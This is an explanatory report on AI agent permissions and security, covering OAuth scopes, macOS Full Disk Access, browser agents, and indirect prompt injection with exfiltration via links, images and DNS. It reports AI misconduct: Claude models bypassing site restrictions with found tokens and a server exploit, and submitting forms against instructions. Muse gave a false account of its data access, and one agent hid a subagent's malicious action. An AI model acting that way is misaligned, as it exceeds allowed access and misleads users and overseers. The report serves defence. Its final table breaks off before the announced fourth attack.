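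Many developers now make these choices. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) counted 177,436 tools that developers created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. Surapani and colleagues cite this count and note that a growing share of the tools take actions. The dataset includes 16,956 servers from the code-sharing site GitHub, found by searching for repositories with at least one star and the phrase "mcp server" in their name, description, tags or introductory file.

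The number measures how many tools are available. A tool needs only one star to be counted, so the total probably includes many that hardly anyone has installed, and it leaves out those that companies built for internal use. The study tracks monthly downloads separately to estimate use. Still, a person who connects several services through MCP relies on several developers' judgments about which permissions are reasonable.

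### One token for every repository

Scopes for code can be as broad as those for mail. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, give the example of a coding assistant that a user connects to GitHub's MCP server. The user authenticates with a "classic" personal access token, an older type of GitHub credential, with the `repo` scope. That token gives the agent about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, and they work in every repository the user can access.

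Suppose the user asks the agent to summarize the open issues in one repository, which are the bug reports and requests that people have posted about the project. The agent needs only two read-only tools for this, with access to that repository alone. But it can still use the other 38 or so tools, and reach all the other repositories, while it reads text that strangers may have written.

Parkinson and colleagues cite a report of an attack that exploited this excess access. A malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. The agent's token already allowed it to read both the public and private repositories and to publish, so it needed no further permission.

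GitHub also offers fine-grained tokens, which a user can restrict to chosen repositories and operations. Parkinson and colleagues say that a token with read access to the one repository would have prevented the attack. But the user's next task might be to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one after that might involve another repository. The user would have to issue a new token each time or accept a broader one. (Their own proposal is to let agents borrow extra authority for limited periods.)

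Even before agents arrived, people rarely limited permissions to what was needed. Parkinson and colleagues cite a figure that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows (automated jobs attached to repositories) had more privileges than they needed. In one vendor's analysis of cloud accounts, identities used only 1% of their permissions. Unused permissions can be riskier with an agent because it chooses its tools anew for each task, while a conventional program keeps doing what its programmers wrote. In a test with 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 agents picked a tool with more privilege than necessary in over 30% of cases.

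The model usually cannot take the breadth of its access into account. Parkinson and colleagues point out that the agent's authority is fixed when someone issues the credential, and that the part of the agent that plans the work cannot see that authority. The model has descriptions of the tools, but they may not include how many repositories the token can access.

### Whose rights the agent uses

In the Gmail and GitHub examples, the agent acts with the user's rights. Google's MCP servers give an agent the same permissions as the person who connected it, so if an employee can't open a colleague's salary file, the employee's agent can't either. The service enforces this limit with its existing access rules. An attacker who takes over such an agent can do at most what that user could do, within the scopes granted to the agent.

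An agent can also act with the rights of its operator, the organisation that runs it. A customer support assistant usually has to, because customers have no accounts on the company's internal systems. Those systems receive the same credential whichever customer is typing, so they can't apply different rules to different customers unless the operator's software passes on who each customer is and checks what they may do. Surapani and colleagues observe that an operator may expose tools that a particular user has no authority to use. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises security teams to verify whom an agent is acting for, because a valid credential doesn't establish which actions somebody has authorised.

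Some arrangements combine the two. Through domain-wide delegation, a Google Workspace administrator can let a service account, which belongs to a program, act as any user in the organisation. The individual users do not see a consent screen. Each call uses one user's rights, but the operator's software chooses which user, so a mistake or an attack could affect many mailboxes instead of one.

A 2026 case at Meta shows what can go wrong when an agent uses its operator's rights. According to Stack Overflow's opinion article *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom*, attackers used Meta's AI support assistant to take over more than 20,000 Instagram accounts in roughly six weeks, including the dormant Obama-era White House account. They asked the assistant to attach an email address they controlled to someone else's account, then requested a password reset to that address.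 The article says Meta confirmed that the assistant had behaved as designed. Meta also confirmed that a separate part of the system should have checked whether the email address belonged to the account, but that check never ran.

This is close to Hardy's original problem. The attackers were not authorized to change the recovery address, but the assistant was, and it made the change at their request. Because they were the assistant's users, they could ask it directly and did not need to hide instructions in a document.

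The article argues that a more capable model would have handed over the same accounts, and that the decision belongs in ordinary code outside the model. That code should take the person's identity from their login session and refuse the change if they don't own the account. The argument is convincing for this case, because nothing an attacker typed into the chat could have altered the result of such a check. The AI's share of the blame is less clear, since a web form without that check would have been just as open to abuse. The article answers that a human support worker might have become suspicious when a stranger tried to redirect a celebrity's recovery email. Companies had relied on that judgement without writing it into software, and they lost it when they replaced the worker with an agent.

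A third possibility is to give the agent its own identity, which Parkinson and colleagues report as recommended practice in the industry. Google's *New enterprise security controls for Workspace Studio enable expanded collaboration use cases* (2026) announced agent identities for Workspace Studio, a tool for building automations without writing code. With a separate identity, an administrator can distinguish the agent's actions from its user's in a log, and can shut out the agent without locking out the user. The identity still needs permissions, and Parkinson and colleagues note that a fixed set large enough for everything a general-purpose agent does will often exceed what any single task requires. If several people use the agent, its operator still has to check who is making each request.

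### Google's rules for Workspace agents

Google changed its terms for agents on 24 November 2026. The change affects Workspace, which has 4 billion users and 13 million organisations according to Thota and Calder (2026) in *Deploying agents safely in your enterprise*. Google's reason, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Requires AI Agents to Access Workspace Through Approved Methods*, is that it built its existing interfaces "for human-paced apps where a valid OAuth token implied user intent." An app normally sends an email because someone has just pressed a button, but when an agent sends one, the token shows only that the user connected the account at some point.

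The new terms require outside agents to use one of two routes that Google manages. Google's *Simplifying agent access while keeping organizations in control* (2026) describes these as the Workspace MCP servers, for agents that run in the cloud or on the web, and a command-line program, for agents that run on a local machine. Conventional apps can keep using the older programming interfaces (REST APIs). Help Net Security's *Google mandates MCP or CLI access for Workspace AI agents* gives the most complete account of the accompanying controls.

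| Measure | What it does | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Separate client IDs | Let administrators and users distinguish agents from ordinary apps | Already a condition for using the MCP servers |
| Confirmations | Make the user approve sensitive operations | Rollout over about two weeks from 24 November 2026 |
| Required routes | Move agents from the REST APIs to the MCP servers or the command-line program | Enforcement from 1 February 2027 |
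| Time-limited approvals | End access after a set period | Planned |
| Blocks on chosen emails, files and folders | Keep them from outside agents | Planned |

The separate client ID is a small but useful change. Previously, a company's list of connected apps could include an agent and a calendar widget with nothing to tell them apart. A developer whose app has both agent and ordinary features may now need two IDs, so an administrator can revoke the agent's access and leave the rest working. However, service accounts with domain-wide delegation cannot carry the agent label. Google's servers still accept their requests and rely on the organisation's delegation settings to control access, but prompt for confirmation of sensitive operations.

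Mynavi News' *Google Workspace、AIエージェントの管理を強化 Gmail送信やファイル共有に事前承認* (2026) lists the operations that need a user's approval: sending mail outside the company, changing who can see a Drive file, and editing data in bulk. Administrators set the policy, and routine work such as drafting an email can proceed without a prompt. These approvals are sensible if users look at what they are approving, since the first two operations are obvious ways for private data to leak. The list doesn't include reading data, so an agent may still search years of correspondence and bring any of it into its context without approval.

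Help Net Security also reports that Google is introducing least-privilege scopes. Judging by the scopes in Google's setup instructions, gmail.readonly still gives access to the entire mailbox rather than only the relevant messages. The planned blocks would come closer to that limit by letting users and administrators put particular emails, files and folders out of reach. However, somebody would have to identify the sensitive items in advance, whereas a user who picks a file to share only has to identify the one item the task needs.

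Reports differ on how strict the February deadline will be. Infosecurity Magazine describes the two routes as mandatory for all Workspace users. Gerke, in *Google zieht die Zügel an*, reports that Google will apply free-tier quotas to agents that keep calling the REST APIs directly, whatever plan their developer pays for. That would limit such agents without blocking them, and an agent that makes few calls might not be affected.

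Quotas have some security value. When Google opened the MCP server for public testing, Google's *New* (2026) listed "unintended large-scale data egress" as a risk, meaning that agents might move large amounts of data out of Workspace. Gerke gives the free limit for the MCP servers as 5,000 requests per day for each project and service. This limit slows down the copying of a whole company's mail, but it does little to protect an individual, since an agent can find and open one confidential message in two requests, as happened with Ariel's email.

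The new terms also forbid AI tool providers to store raw Workspace data permanently or train models on it, and they let providers keep derived material, such as memory indexes and user profiles, for at most 30 days. Revoking a tool's token does not delete data the provider already holds, but the terms require the provider to delete a user's data when the user disconnects the tool. Because this requirement is contractual, it protects users only as far as providers comply with it.

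### Connections that nobody uses

According to Help Net Security, Google says that access ends immediately when a user or administrator revokes an OAuth grant. But people forget to revoke access. A user who connected a mailbox to check one invoice gets no reminder when the task is over, and the refresh token keeps working.

Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* summarises figures from Arrakis Security, a security vendor, on how common this is among company agents. Arrakis examined thousands of agents in its customers' live systems over 12 weeks. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run in 60 days, and 44% had not run in 180 days. These idle agents still had their credentials and connections. Tal Baron, the company's chief executive, says nobody removes them because "in most companies nobody owns it".

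The second figure is better evidence of abandonment. Some agents run only once a quarter, so 60 days without activity doesn't prove that they've been abandoned, but 180 days would include at least one run of a quarterly job. Both figures come from a firm with a commercial interest in the problem, and its customers may not be typical. The figures also cover agents that companies built into their own systems, so they don't measure how many people have forgotten a connector in a personal assistant.

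An unused agent can still be a risk if outsiders can start it. Arrakis found that outsiders could start about a quarter of the dormant agents through an unsigned webhook, a web address that starts a program when it receives a request, without checking who sent it. If that share applies to the 76%, roughly one in five enabled agents was dormant and could be started by outsiders. Such an agent would run with whatever access it had when its owners last used it.

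The configurations of 19% of the agents contained keys or tokens that never expired. Seventy percent of the agents had at least one connection that Arrakis classed as sensitive, a broad category that includes marketing platforms and AI services as well as cloud storage. Some agents could pass a task to a second agent with separate credentials and receive the result. The first agent can then obtain data that its own permissions do not cover, and an administrator who reviewed only those permissions would miss this access.

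Google's planned time-limited approvals would end forgotten connections, because access would expire unless somebody renewed it. They could also interrupt agents that people want to run unattended. For example, a quarterly report could fail because its approval expired a week earlier. Until such limits arrive, the user or administrator has to review the list of connected apps periodically and remove those that no current task uses.

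## Access to a whole computer or a logged-in browser

An agent that runs on the user's computer, or in a browser where the user is logged in, may not need a connector. The operating system gives it much the same access as the user's other programs, and websites treat its requests as the user's own. This is the broadest kind of ambient access and the hardest to review, because no settings page lists everything the user can open.

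### Files, keys and environment variables

Coding agents usually work through a shell, a program that runs typed commands. Each command runs under the user's account, so it can open almost any file the user can, including files that hold passwords and keys. Keys may also be in environment variables, named values that a program passes on to the programs it starts. If a developer stores a cloud provider's key in an environment variable for a backup script, an agent started from the same shell normally receives the key too, even if nobody chose to give it to the agent. Every command the agent runs normally receives it as well.

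*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes the same problem for agents that run in the cloud. Goel models an agent as A = (M, T, E, P), where M is the language model, T its tools, E the environment in which the tools run, and P the authority available to it. The risk comes from any authority in P that the task doesn't need, because the tool calls carry it too. Even a tool for running tests gives those tests access to whatever keys E contains.

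A sandbox offers limited protection if the agent can start jobs that run outside it. In one of Goel's scenarios, an agent in a restricted container can trigger the automated jobs that build and deploy a company's software. Those jobs run with production credentials, and their logs may contain tokens that the agent can read.

Goel also ran a small experiment with an agent based on GPT-5.1, which had five tools, including a shell and web requests. Without safeguards, the agent behaved unsafely in these shares of ten runs per scenario:

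- In 40%, it used the shell when the file tools would have been enough.
- In 90%, it followed instructions planted in a repository's files.
- In 100%, it accessed secrets through environment variables.
- In 100%, it ran pipeline scripts that sent secrets out.

Ten runs of a scenario designed to expose a risk can't establish how common that risk is in ordinary work. The 40% figure is still interesting because no attacker was involved, and the agent chose a more powerful tool than it needed. Goel found that simple safeguards substantially reduced unsafe behaviour in this set-up. For environment variables, the safeguard was to remove the secrets before the agent could reach them.

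On a Mac, a shell agent can also inherit privacy permissions. The Eclectic Light Company's *Privacy* (2026) explains that macOS attributes each command-line tool to the graphical app responsible for it, which is usually Terminal. To let the tool access the whole disk, a user has to give Terminal that access. Someone who gave Terminal full access years ago for a backup script has therefore also given it to any coding agent they now run from Terminal.

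### Why a Mac exposes more than an iPhone

By default, apps on iPhones and iPads can't read each other's data, a restriction called sandboxing. *Apple Is Going to Further Tighten the Screws on Full Disk Access* (Gruber, 2026) compares what Muse, a personal agent made by Meta, can access on an iPhone and on a Mac. Even if an iPhone user agrees to everything Muse requests, Muse still can't read their email or their encrypted iMessage or WhatsApp messages. A Mac user who agrees to everything gives Muse access to almost the entire startup drive.

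According to Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS*, Mac apps need the user's consent to open files in Documents, Downloads, Desktop, iCloud Drive and network volumes. They also need permission to control other apps, because an app could otherwise get around the file protections by having another app open files for it.

Full Disk Access bypasses most of this. Shivam's *AI agents take over PCs built for humans, forcing operating system rethink* (2026) lists what it opens, including Time Machine backups, some administrative settings, and data from Mail, Messages and Safari. Full Disk Access still can't override the ordinary file permissions that separate one account on a computer from another, according to the Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, privacy and TCC* (2025).

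Apple designed Full Disk Access for backup software, which has to copy everything. Shivam observes that an agent with the same permission can also interpret what it reads and act on it. Engadget's *Apple sounds the alarm on AI agents and 'Full Disk Access'* reports that desktop agents such as OpenClaw, Dots and Muse often encourage users to turn on this permission.

Gruber believes many Mac users agree to such requests because they assume Apple would never let them allow anything truly dangerous, as on their phones. He offers no data, but his explanation fits the surveys by Roesner and colleagues, in which many people thought a permission allowed less than it did.

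Apple had already made the Mac slightly more like the iPhone in how it separates apps' data. According to release notes quoted in The Eclectic Light Company's *What just changed in XProtect?* (2026), macOS 27 by default blocks apps from opening files in another developer's app containers, whereas earlier versions asked the user. The user can still allow access in the settings.

An agent that operates the screen works from screenshots, so its context may include any visible window, notification or document, even if the agent has no access to files. In macOS 27.2, a single setting called Device Control and Data Access lets an app record the screen, monitor the keyboard, control other apps, and read and send email, according to IBTimes Australia's *Apple Tightens Mac Security in macOS 27.3 to Rein In AI Agents*.

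### The dispute over Muse and private messages

Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent, in the United States on 8 September 2026. Fast Company Middle East reports that each user's agent runs on its own virtual machine in the cloud, which stores the user's data and credentials. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes a separate component, Sentinel, that allows each proposed action, blocks it or asks the user to approve it. Meta says users can limit a permission to a particular task, service, transaction or period.

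Jason Aten, a technology columnist for Inc., installed Muse on his iPhone and on a Mac mini he uses to test agents. According to a timeline in Centrum.cz's *Metin agent Muse tvrdil, že viděl jen notifikace*, Muse sent him a notification on 19 September suggesting an article idea. The idea came from a private conversation in Apple's Messages app, and the notification also mentioned an editor's message about a deadline.

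When Aten asked Muse where it got the information, it replied that its Mac app had read the notifications on his screen. Aten doubted that notifications could explain so much detail, so he investigated. Tom's Hardware's *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data* reports that he found Muse was syncing the Mac's Messages database and had reached row 187,462. He said he had never given Muse Full Disk Access.

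Meta replied on 30 September. Reuters' *Apple says it will flag AI requests for Mac data* quotes Meta spokesperson Andy Stone as saying that Muse can read messages only if the user has enabled both Full Disk Access and Muse's own Messages connector. David Singleton of Meta Superintelligence Labs acknowledged that Muse's explanation about notifications was wrong, but Meta did not concede any unauthorised access. Asking an agent what it can read is evidently a poor way to find out, because the model may produce a plausible answer that isn't based on the permissions its software holds.

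Independent tests support Meta on Full Disk Access. In *Muse privacy and trust*, Reece (2026) describes adding code to his own Mac app, which, like Muse, runs outside a sandbox. macOS blocked the code from reading the Messages database. When he tried to have the app read it through Terminal, macOS displayed a prompt that Aten would presumably have noticed. Another developer, Jeff Johnson, recorded Muse's set-up on a virtual Mac. In *Unspecified Full Disk Access Screw Tightening*, Tsai (2026) quotes Johnson's finding that an app can open the relevant settings page but only the user can turn on the access. Johnson concluded that Aten must have done so at some point.

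Aten's account is less clear on this point. Heer (2026), in *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS*, reads Aten's second article as implying that Aten turned Full Disk Access on and then off again, and that Muse could still read messages afterwards. Heer notes that this would indicate a possible security flaw in macOS. A more ordinary explanation is that Muse copied the messages while it had access, but that would not explain its knowledge of any conversations that took place after Aten turned the access off.

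The second opt-in, the Messages connector, is still in dispute. Aten says he explicitly declined to connect Messages and later found the connector enabled in Muse's settings. Centrum.cz lists explanations that nobody has ruled out, including a forgotten permission, a fault in the interface, a misreading of what the database had synced, and a real bug. Reece's and Johnson's tests can't settle the question, because the connector is a setting in Meta's software and macOS doesn't enforce it as it does Full Disk Access. Once a user grants Full Disk Access, only Meta's own code keeps Muse out of Messages.

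Whatever happened, neither the iPhone's sandbox nor the separate test computer kept Aten's conversations private. The same messages were on the Mac mini, where Full Disk Access could expose them, and the other people in those conversations had no say in this. Engadget reports that some people run agents on dedicated machines to reduce the risk, but this doesn't help much if they sign in to their usual accounts there.

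### Apple's statement and the controls in macOS 27.3

Apple responded on 2 October with a short post for developers. Apple said some developers were using Full Disk Access in ways that could expose users' files, mail, messages and browsing history without their full understanding. Communication apps, it said, could also compromise the privacy of the people users talk to. Apple promised more controls that would require "very explicit user action", and warned that the risks would grow as agents became more capable. The post did not mention Meta or Muse.

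Mac developers and writers agreed that there was a problem but worried about the remedy. Gruber uses several apps that need Full Disk Access and feared he would have to authorise everything they did. Tsai, whose own products include the spam filter SpamSieve, argued that Apple was treating a missing feature as a failure to warn people. SpamSieve needs the user's mail but not their browsing history, and Full Disk Access gives it both. He added that users can't see what an app has done with the access. Someone who installs Muse probably wants it to read some of their messages or mail, so a sterner warning only discourages them from using the only way to allow that.

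Heer was concerned about competition. Apple's own assistant, Siri, can access apps unless the user excludes them, while rival agents have to request access, and tighter rules would widen that gap. He doesn't believe Apple's motive is to protect Siri. But Apple decides what its competitors' agents can read, and tighter rules would affect them the same way whatever Apple's reasons.

IBTimes UK's *Apple's MacOS 27.3 May Tighten AI Access* reports that a researcher known as pdfu found signs of new controls in the first beta of macOS 27.3, released on 3 November. These were a new restriction on Full Disk Access, which was switched off, and an unfinished feature called Private Folders for granting access one folder at a time. Apple announced its new controls in mid-November with the second beta. The table draws on IBTimes Australia and on Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing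 overreaching AI agents* (2026).

| Matter | macOS 27.2 | macOS 27.3 betas |
|---|---|---|
| Control of other apps | One setting, Device Control and Data Access | Two settings: Accessibility for assistive technology, and System & App Protection Override for automation |
| Which apps an agent can control | All, under the one setting | Those the user chooses, for instance Mail but not Messages |
| How long permission lasts | Until the user withdraws it | The same, or the user can make the app ask each time |
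| Visible sign of use | No dedicated indicator | A menu-bar indicator when one app controls another through the override |
| Full Disk Access | Access to nearly everything | Still available, but with a detailed warning and encouragement to choose particular folders |

The warning says that the user's Mac "will not be able to protect your data" from the app, according to Engadget's *Apple adds new disk controls to prevent AI agents from running amok*. The user then has to review a list of what the app could do, such as changing, deleting and exporting all their data.

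The choice of apps and folders probably improves security more than the warning does, because it limits the agent even if the user doesn't read carefully. If an agent is restricted to Mail, a mistake or a malicious instruction can't make it use the override to open Messages. But the folder option may not help with the case that started the dispute. IBTimes UK reports that in early November it was unclear whether Private Folders could grant access to the folder containing the Messages database. If it can't, someone who wants an agent to read their messages may still have to give it access to the rest of the disk.

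According to Help Net Security, the indicator appears when one app controls another through the override. An agent that copies a database using Full Disk Access doesn't control another app, so the indicator might never appear. Some testers dislike the indicator because it also appears for trusted tools, such as window managers, and they can't dismiss it.

Existing permissions stay valid, so a user who gave Muse Full Disk Access in September will keep sharing everything with it until they change the setting. Developers of backup and assistive software can apply for entitlements that keep the old behaviour for new installations.

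According to the German report *macOS 27.3*, developers have suggested narrower permissions than Apple offers, such as read-only access, time-limited access, and permanently excluded folders. A file-search tool, for example, may need only the names and locations of files. Read-only access would suit an agent that summarises messages, but the agent could still pass on what it read.

macOS 27.3 was still in beta in early December, so details could change before release. TecnoAndroid's *macOS 27.3 beta 3 pubblica* reports that the third public beta had just come out and that Apple was expected to release the final version that month. This beta removed some hidden switches that had let testers turn off the new protections. It also made granting Full Disk Access a little easier by displaying the apps that had recently requested it.

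### One agent across every website

When a user logs in to a website, the site usually gives the browser a session cookie, a piece of data that the browser sends with later requests and the site accepts as proof of the user's identity. An agent that controls the browser can therefore get into the user's mail, bank or company records without a password, as long as the user is still logged in. The cookie has no equivalent of OAuth scopes, so it generally permits whatever the user can do on the site, though some sites ask for the password again before a payment or an account change.

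Browsers keep websites apart through the same-origin policy, which prevents code on one site from reading pages on another. If a supplier's website is open in one tab and the user's mailbox in the next, the supplier's code can't read the mail. The user can read both, of course, and copy text from one to the other. So can an agent that operates the browser for them:

1. The agent opens the supplier's page, and the text on it enters the model's context.
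2. The model writes a tool call to open the mailbox, and the browser attaches the mailbox's cookie as usual.
3. The text of a message enters the same context.
4. A later tool call can type any of that text into a form on a third site.

The supplier's code never reads the mailbox during this sequence, so the same-origin policy has nothing to block. The policy still works as designed, but the information now passes between sites through the model's context. Whether the agent moves data from one site to another depends on what the model writes and on any checks in the surrounding software.

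Other programs in the browser may also be able to misuse the agent's access. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports research that the security company Manifold Security published in July 2026 on Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension. Claude for Chrome has nine built-in tasks, which it starts when the user clicks. Manifold found that it did not check whether a person had clicked, so another extension could fake the click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. Manifold rated the flaw as high severity by default, and as critical for users who had turned on "Act without asking" mode, because Claude would then read the data without any visible sign.

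This is another confused deputy. Manifold says any installed extension could do this, which would include one the user had never allowed to read their mail. However, the user must first install a malicious extension, and the faked click starts one of Claude's existing tasks, not any task the attacker chooses. Roesner and colleagues' rule that only physical input counts would have blocked the click.

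### Harm without an attacker

An agent with broad access can also do damage when nobody is trying to misuse it. Axios mentions Summer Yue, a Meta employee who posted about an OpenClaw agent deleting files from her Mac. Anthropic's October 2026 report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, gives a fuller account of unwanted behaviour. It covers Claude models that acted on real websites in ways nobody had intended, including sites run by US government agencies. Search Engine Journal summarises the report in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

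Anthropic describes most of these cases as persistence, meaning that the model worked around a restriction when it couldn't complete the task as given. In one evaluation, Claude Mythos Preview hit an error in a university's public analysis tool. To finish its calculations, it exploited a flaw in a script on the university's server to run commands there. In another, Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens in a settings file that a local government's property map sends to every visitor's browser. It used them to query the map's server directly and reached public data that normally costs money. A model that uses whatever token it finds could also use a key in a user's environment variables.

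Anthropic had instructed Claude Haiku 4.5 to stop before submitting a form, but the model submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page. An unreleased model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. Both did this without a hostile instruction. In a logged-in browser, a model that mistakes the final button for an earlier step could place an order or send an unfinished application in the user's name.

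In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to the Philadelphia police. It was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was about an unsolved homicide. It claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page, although the page didn't describe a suspect. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but didn't mention submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the model was probably producing example content rather than trying to deceive anyone. The police system marked the tip as spam, and the department found no sign of unauthorised access to its systems.

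Anthropic considers the real-world impact of these incidents minimal. They happened in the company's own evaluations and internal work, so they don't show how often agents behave this way in customers' browsers. They show that instructions are a weak substitute for limits on access, since the people who wrote the instructions hadn't foreseen a form for reporting murders. Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, but someone who uses an agent to browse the web can't do that. Such incidents may also be hard to notice. Claude sent the tip on 18 July, and according to the police, Anthropic did not discover it until 28 September.

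## How content an agent reads can direct its tools and carry data out

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker tries to misuse an agent by putting instructions in an email, a web page or other content that it reads for its user. This differs from the false tip Claude sent to the police, where nobody was trying to misuse it. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the term in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), an early account of the attack. Earlier researchers had assumed that attackers typed their own prompts, for instance to get a chatbot to break its rules. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that when an application retrieves outside text for its model, a stranger can attack other people's assistants without logging in to them.

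The paper demonstrated such attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications built with GPT-4. It showed that the attacks were possible but did not measure how often they worked. It also predicted data theft, instructions that persist between conversations, and attacks that spread from one user to another. Researchers have since demonstrated all three on a commercial product.

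### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

The programmer Simon Willison coined the broader term "prompt injection" in 2022, naming it after SQL injection, an older attack on databases (Willison, 2025, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*). In SQL injection, an attacker enters database commands where a program expects data, such as a customer's name, and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this by sending the program's own commands to the database separately from the data. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts that there will ever be such a complete fix for prompt injection in language models.

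*LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) compares the problem to one in the old telephone network. Control signals travelled on the same channel as voices, so a caller could command the network by whistling the right tone. A redesign that became standard in the 1980s moved the signals to a separate channel, so whistling no longer worked.

A language model receives the user's question, the invoice and the output of earlier tool calls as one sequence of tokens, with no separate channel for commands. Labels such as Codex's roles help only to the extent that the model has learned to follow them.

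Training adds to the problem because developers make models useful by training them to follow written instructions. Willison observes that models will also follow instructions from someone other than the user or operator. Developers can mark which text is data, run software that looks for attacks, or train a model to give less weight to instructions inside documents. The NCSC lists all three as active areas of research, but argues that they impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't inherently have one.

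Even a careful reader can't always tell instructions from data by wording alone. "Please pay by 30 June" on an invoice is an instruction, but it is also a fact the agent should report. If a user asks an agent to install a program by following its manual, the instructions in the manual are part of the task. Software therefore can't simply delete every sentence that gives an order. Whether the agent should follow an instruction depends on what the user asked for, and an attacker can try to make a hostile message look like part of that request.

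### Where other people can put text

An attacker needs a place where they can write and the agent will later read. Most of these places exist so that people can communicate or work together:

- **Mail.** Anyone who knows a user's address can send a message, and the agent may read it during an unrelated search.
- **Calendars.** An invitation has a description, which its sender writes.
- **Shared documents.** A file in cloud storage can contain instructions in its text or in its metadata, the information stored about the file.
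- **Issue trackers and business records.** Strangers can often post issues on public software projects. Customer databases and chat channels also hold text from many people.
- **Web pages.** Greshake and colleagues found that text on a page could affect Bing Chat in the browser's sidebar even when the text was invisible to the user.
- **Tools.** A tool's developer writes the description that the model reads before choosing it, and the tool's output enters the context too.
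- **Stored memory.** An agent may save an instruction from one conversation and read it again in the next.

Much of this list comes from Radware's *ShadowLeak*, which describes one of the attacks below. Radware tested only Gmail and inferred that its method would work through other connectors. Separate research supports the last two entries. 凤凰网's *Claude Code被轻易攻破，仅需一个假工具* (2026) reports a study in which a malicious tool's description and output together led older versions of six popular coding tools to run an attacker's code. The United Nations University (UNU) reports a finding that Microsoft's Copilot wrote a web page's hidden instructions into its memory when a user asked for a summary.

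A document can contain text that its author has hidden from human readers but that software still extracts for the model, so checking the document by eye is not enough.

### The lethal trifecta

Reading a hostile instruction doesn't by itself leak anything. Willison identifies three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent, and calls the combination the "lethal trifecta":

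1. The agent has access to private data.
2. It reads content that an attacker could have written.
3. It can communicate with the outside world in a way that could carry the data to the attacker.

Removing any one of them stops the theft. Without private data, there is nothing to steal. Without outside content, the attacker has no way to give the agent instructions. Without an outlet, the agent might follow the instructions and collect the data, but the attacker would never receive it. This protection works even if the attacker fools the model every time, so it doesn't depend on how well the model recognises attacks. (Meta's later "Rule of Two" turns a similar idea into a rule for designing agents.)

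The three conditions are hard to separate in practice. The GitHub connection in the attack that Parkinson and colleagues cite met all of them, since it could read strangers' issues, open private repositories and publish text. A mailbox alone meets two, because its old messages are private data and its new ones can come from anyone. Many mail connections can also send messages, which meets the third.

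Combining harmless tools can have the same result. One developer may offer a tool that reads private notes, and another may offer one that fetches web pages. Neither can know that a user has connected both. Willison criticises the Model Context Protocol for encouraging people to mix tools like this. He notes that a company can fix a dangerous combination in its own product but can't protect users who assemble one themselves.

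### What can go wrong without theft

The trifecta is a test only for data theft. An agent that can't send data out can still delete it, change it or give its user a false answer.

The security company PromptArmor showed that an attacker could delete a user's data through Cortex Code, a coding agent made by the database company Snowflake. According to The Insider's *ИИ-агент Snowflake обошел собственную защиту*, the attack began when a user opened a repository or other source containing hidden instructions. The agent ran a command outside its sandbox without asking for approval, and the resulting program used the agent's stored credentials to copy and then delete every table in the user's Snowflake database. The deletion would have worked even if the program had no way to send the copied data out.

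Cortex Code had also passed part of the work to a second agent. In one test, the main agent warned the user not to run a malicious instruction it had found, but did not mention that the second agent had already run it. Snowflake released a fix on 28 February 2026, about three weeks after PromptArmor reported the flaw.

Making an agent give a false answer requires even less access. The Record describes a job applicant who hides text in a CV to make a screening system approve it. The agent needs access only to the CV, and the applicant benefits from the answer without receiving any data. Attackers can also use injected instructions to suppress negative reviews and bias an agent's answer, according to The Hacker News' *OpenClaw AI Agent Flaws Could Enable Prompt Injection and Data Exfiltration* (2026). Greshake and colleagues expected people to fall for manipulated summaries because chatbots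 sound authoritative, especially when the original is long or in a language the user can't read, as many documents given to agents are.

### How data can leave

An agent can exfiltrate private data, meaning send it to someone who should not have it, without writing to the attacker. Many ordinary functions can transmit a few words, which may be enough to contain a password or a home address.

Data most commonly gets out through links. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that requesting a web page sends the site the page's full address, which the site commonly records. An attacker who gets an agent to put private data into an address on the attacker's own site can read that data in the site's records as soon as anyone requests the page, even if the page is blank.

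Sometimes the user has to click the link, but software often makes the request automatically. A chat window may load an **image** from the address when it displays the agent's answer. Messaging apps such as Telegram and Discord can fetch a page to display a **preview** of a link. PromptArmor found that these previews could leak data from OpenClaw, a personal agent people can use through such apps, as soon as the agent replied. The agent may also have a **browsing tool** that requests the page directly, and then nothing has to appear on the user's screen.

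**Tools that write** are a more obvious way to carry data out. An agent that can send mail, share a file, post a comment or fill in a form can put private text in any of them. These actions usually leave a visible record, but people may not look at it until much later.

The hardest outlets to anticipate are in supporting services. Sandboxed code may still need to install packages or look up the names of other computers. OpenAI designed ChatGPT's code sandbox without direct internet access, but researchers at the security company Check Point found that its name lookups could carry data out. The Hacker News (2026) reports that OpenAI fixed this flaw on 20 February 2026 and that there was no evidence of malicious use.

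### Four attacks on commercial assistants

Security researchers demonstrated each of the following attacks and reported it to the company concerned before publishing.

| Attack and product | Where the instructions entered | What the agent read | How the data left | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | An email | The employee's internal files and messages | An image that the chat window loaded | Changed its servers by May 2025 |
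| ShadowLeak, ChatGPT Deep Research | An email | A name and address in another email | A web request by the agent | Fixed the flaw in August 2025 |
| ZombieAgent, ChatGPT | An email or a shared file | Connected accounts, chats and memory | Web requests to addresses the attacker had supplied | Fixed the flaw in December 2025 |
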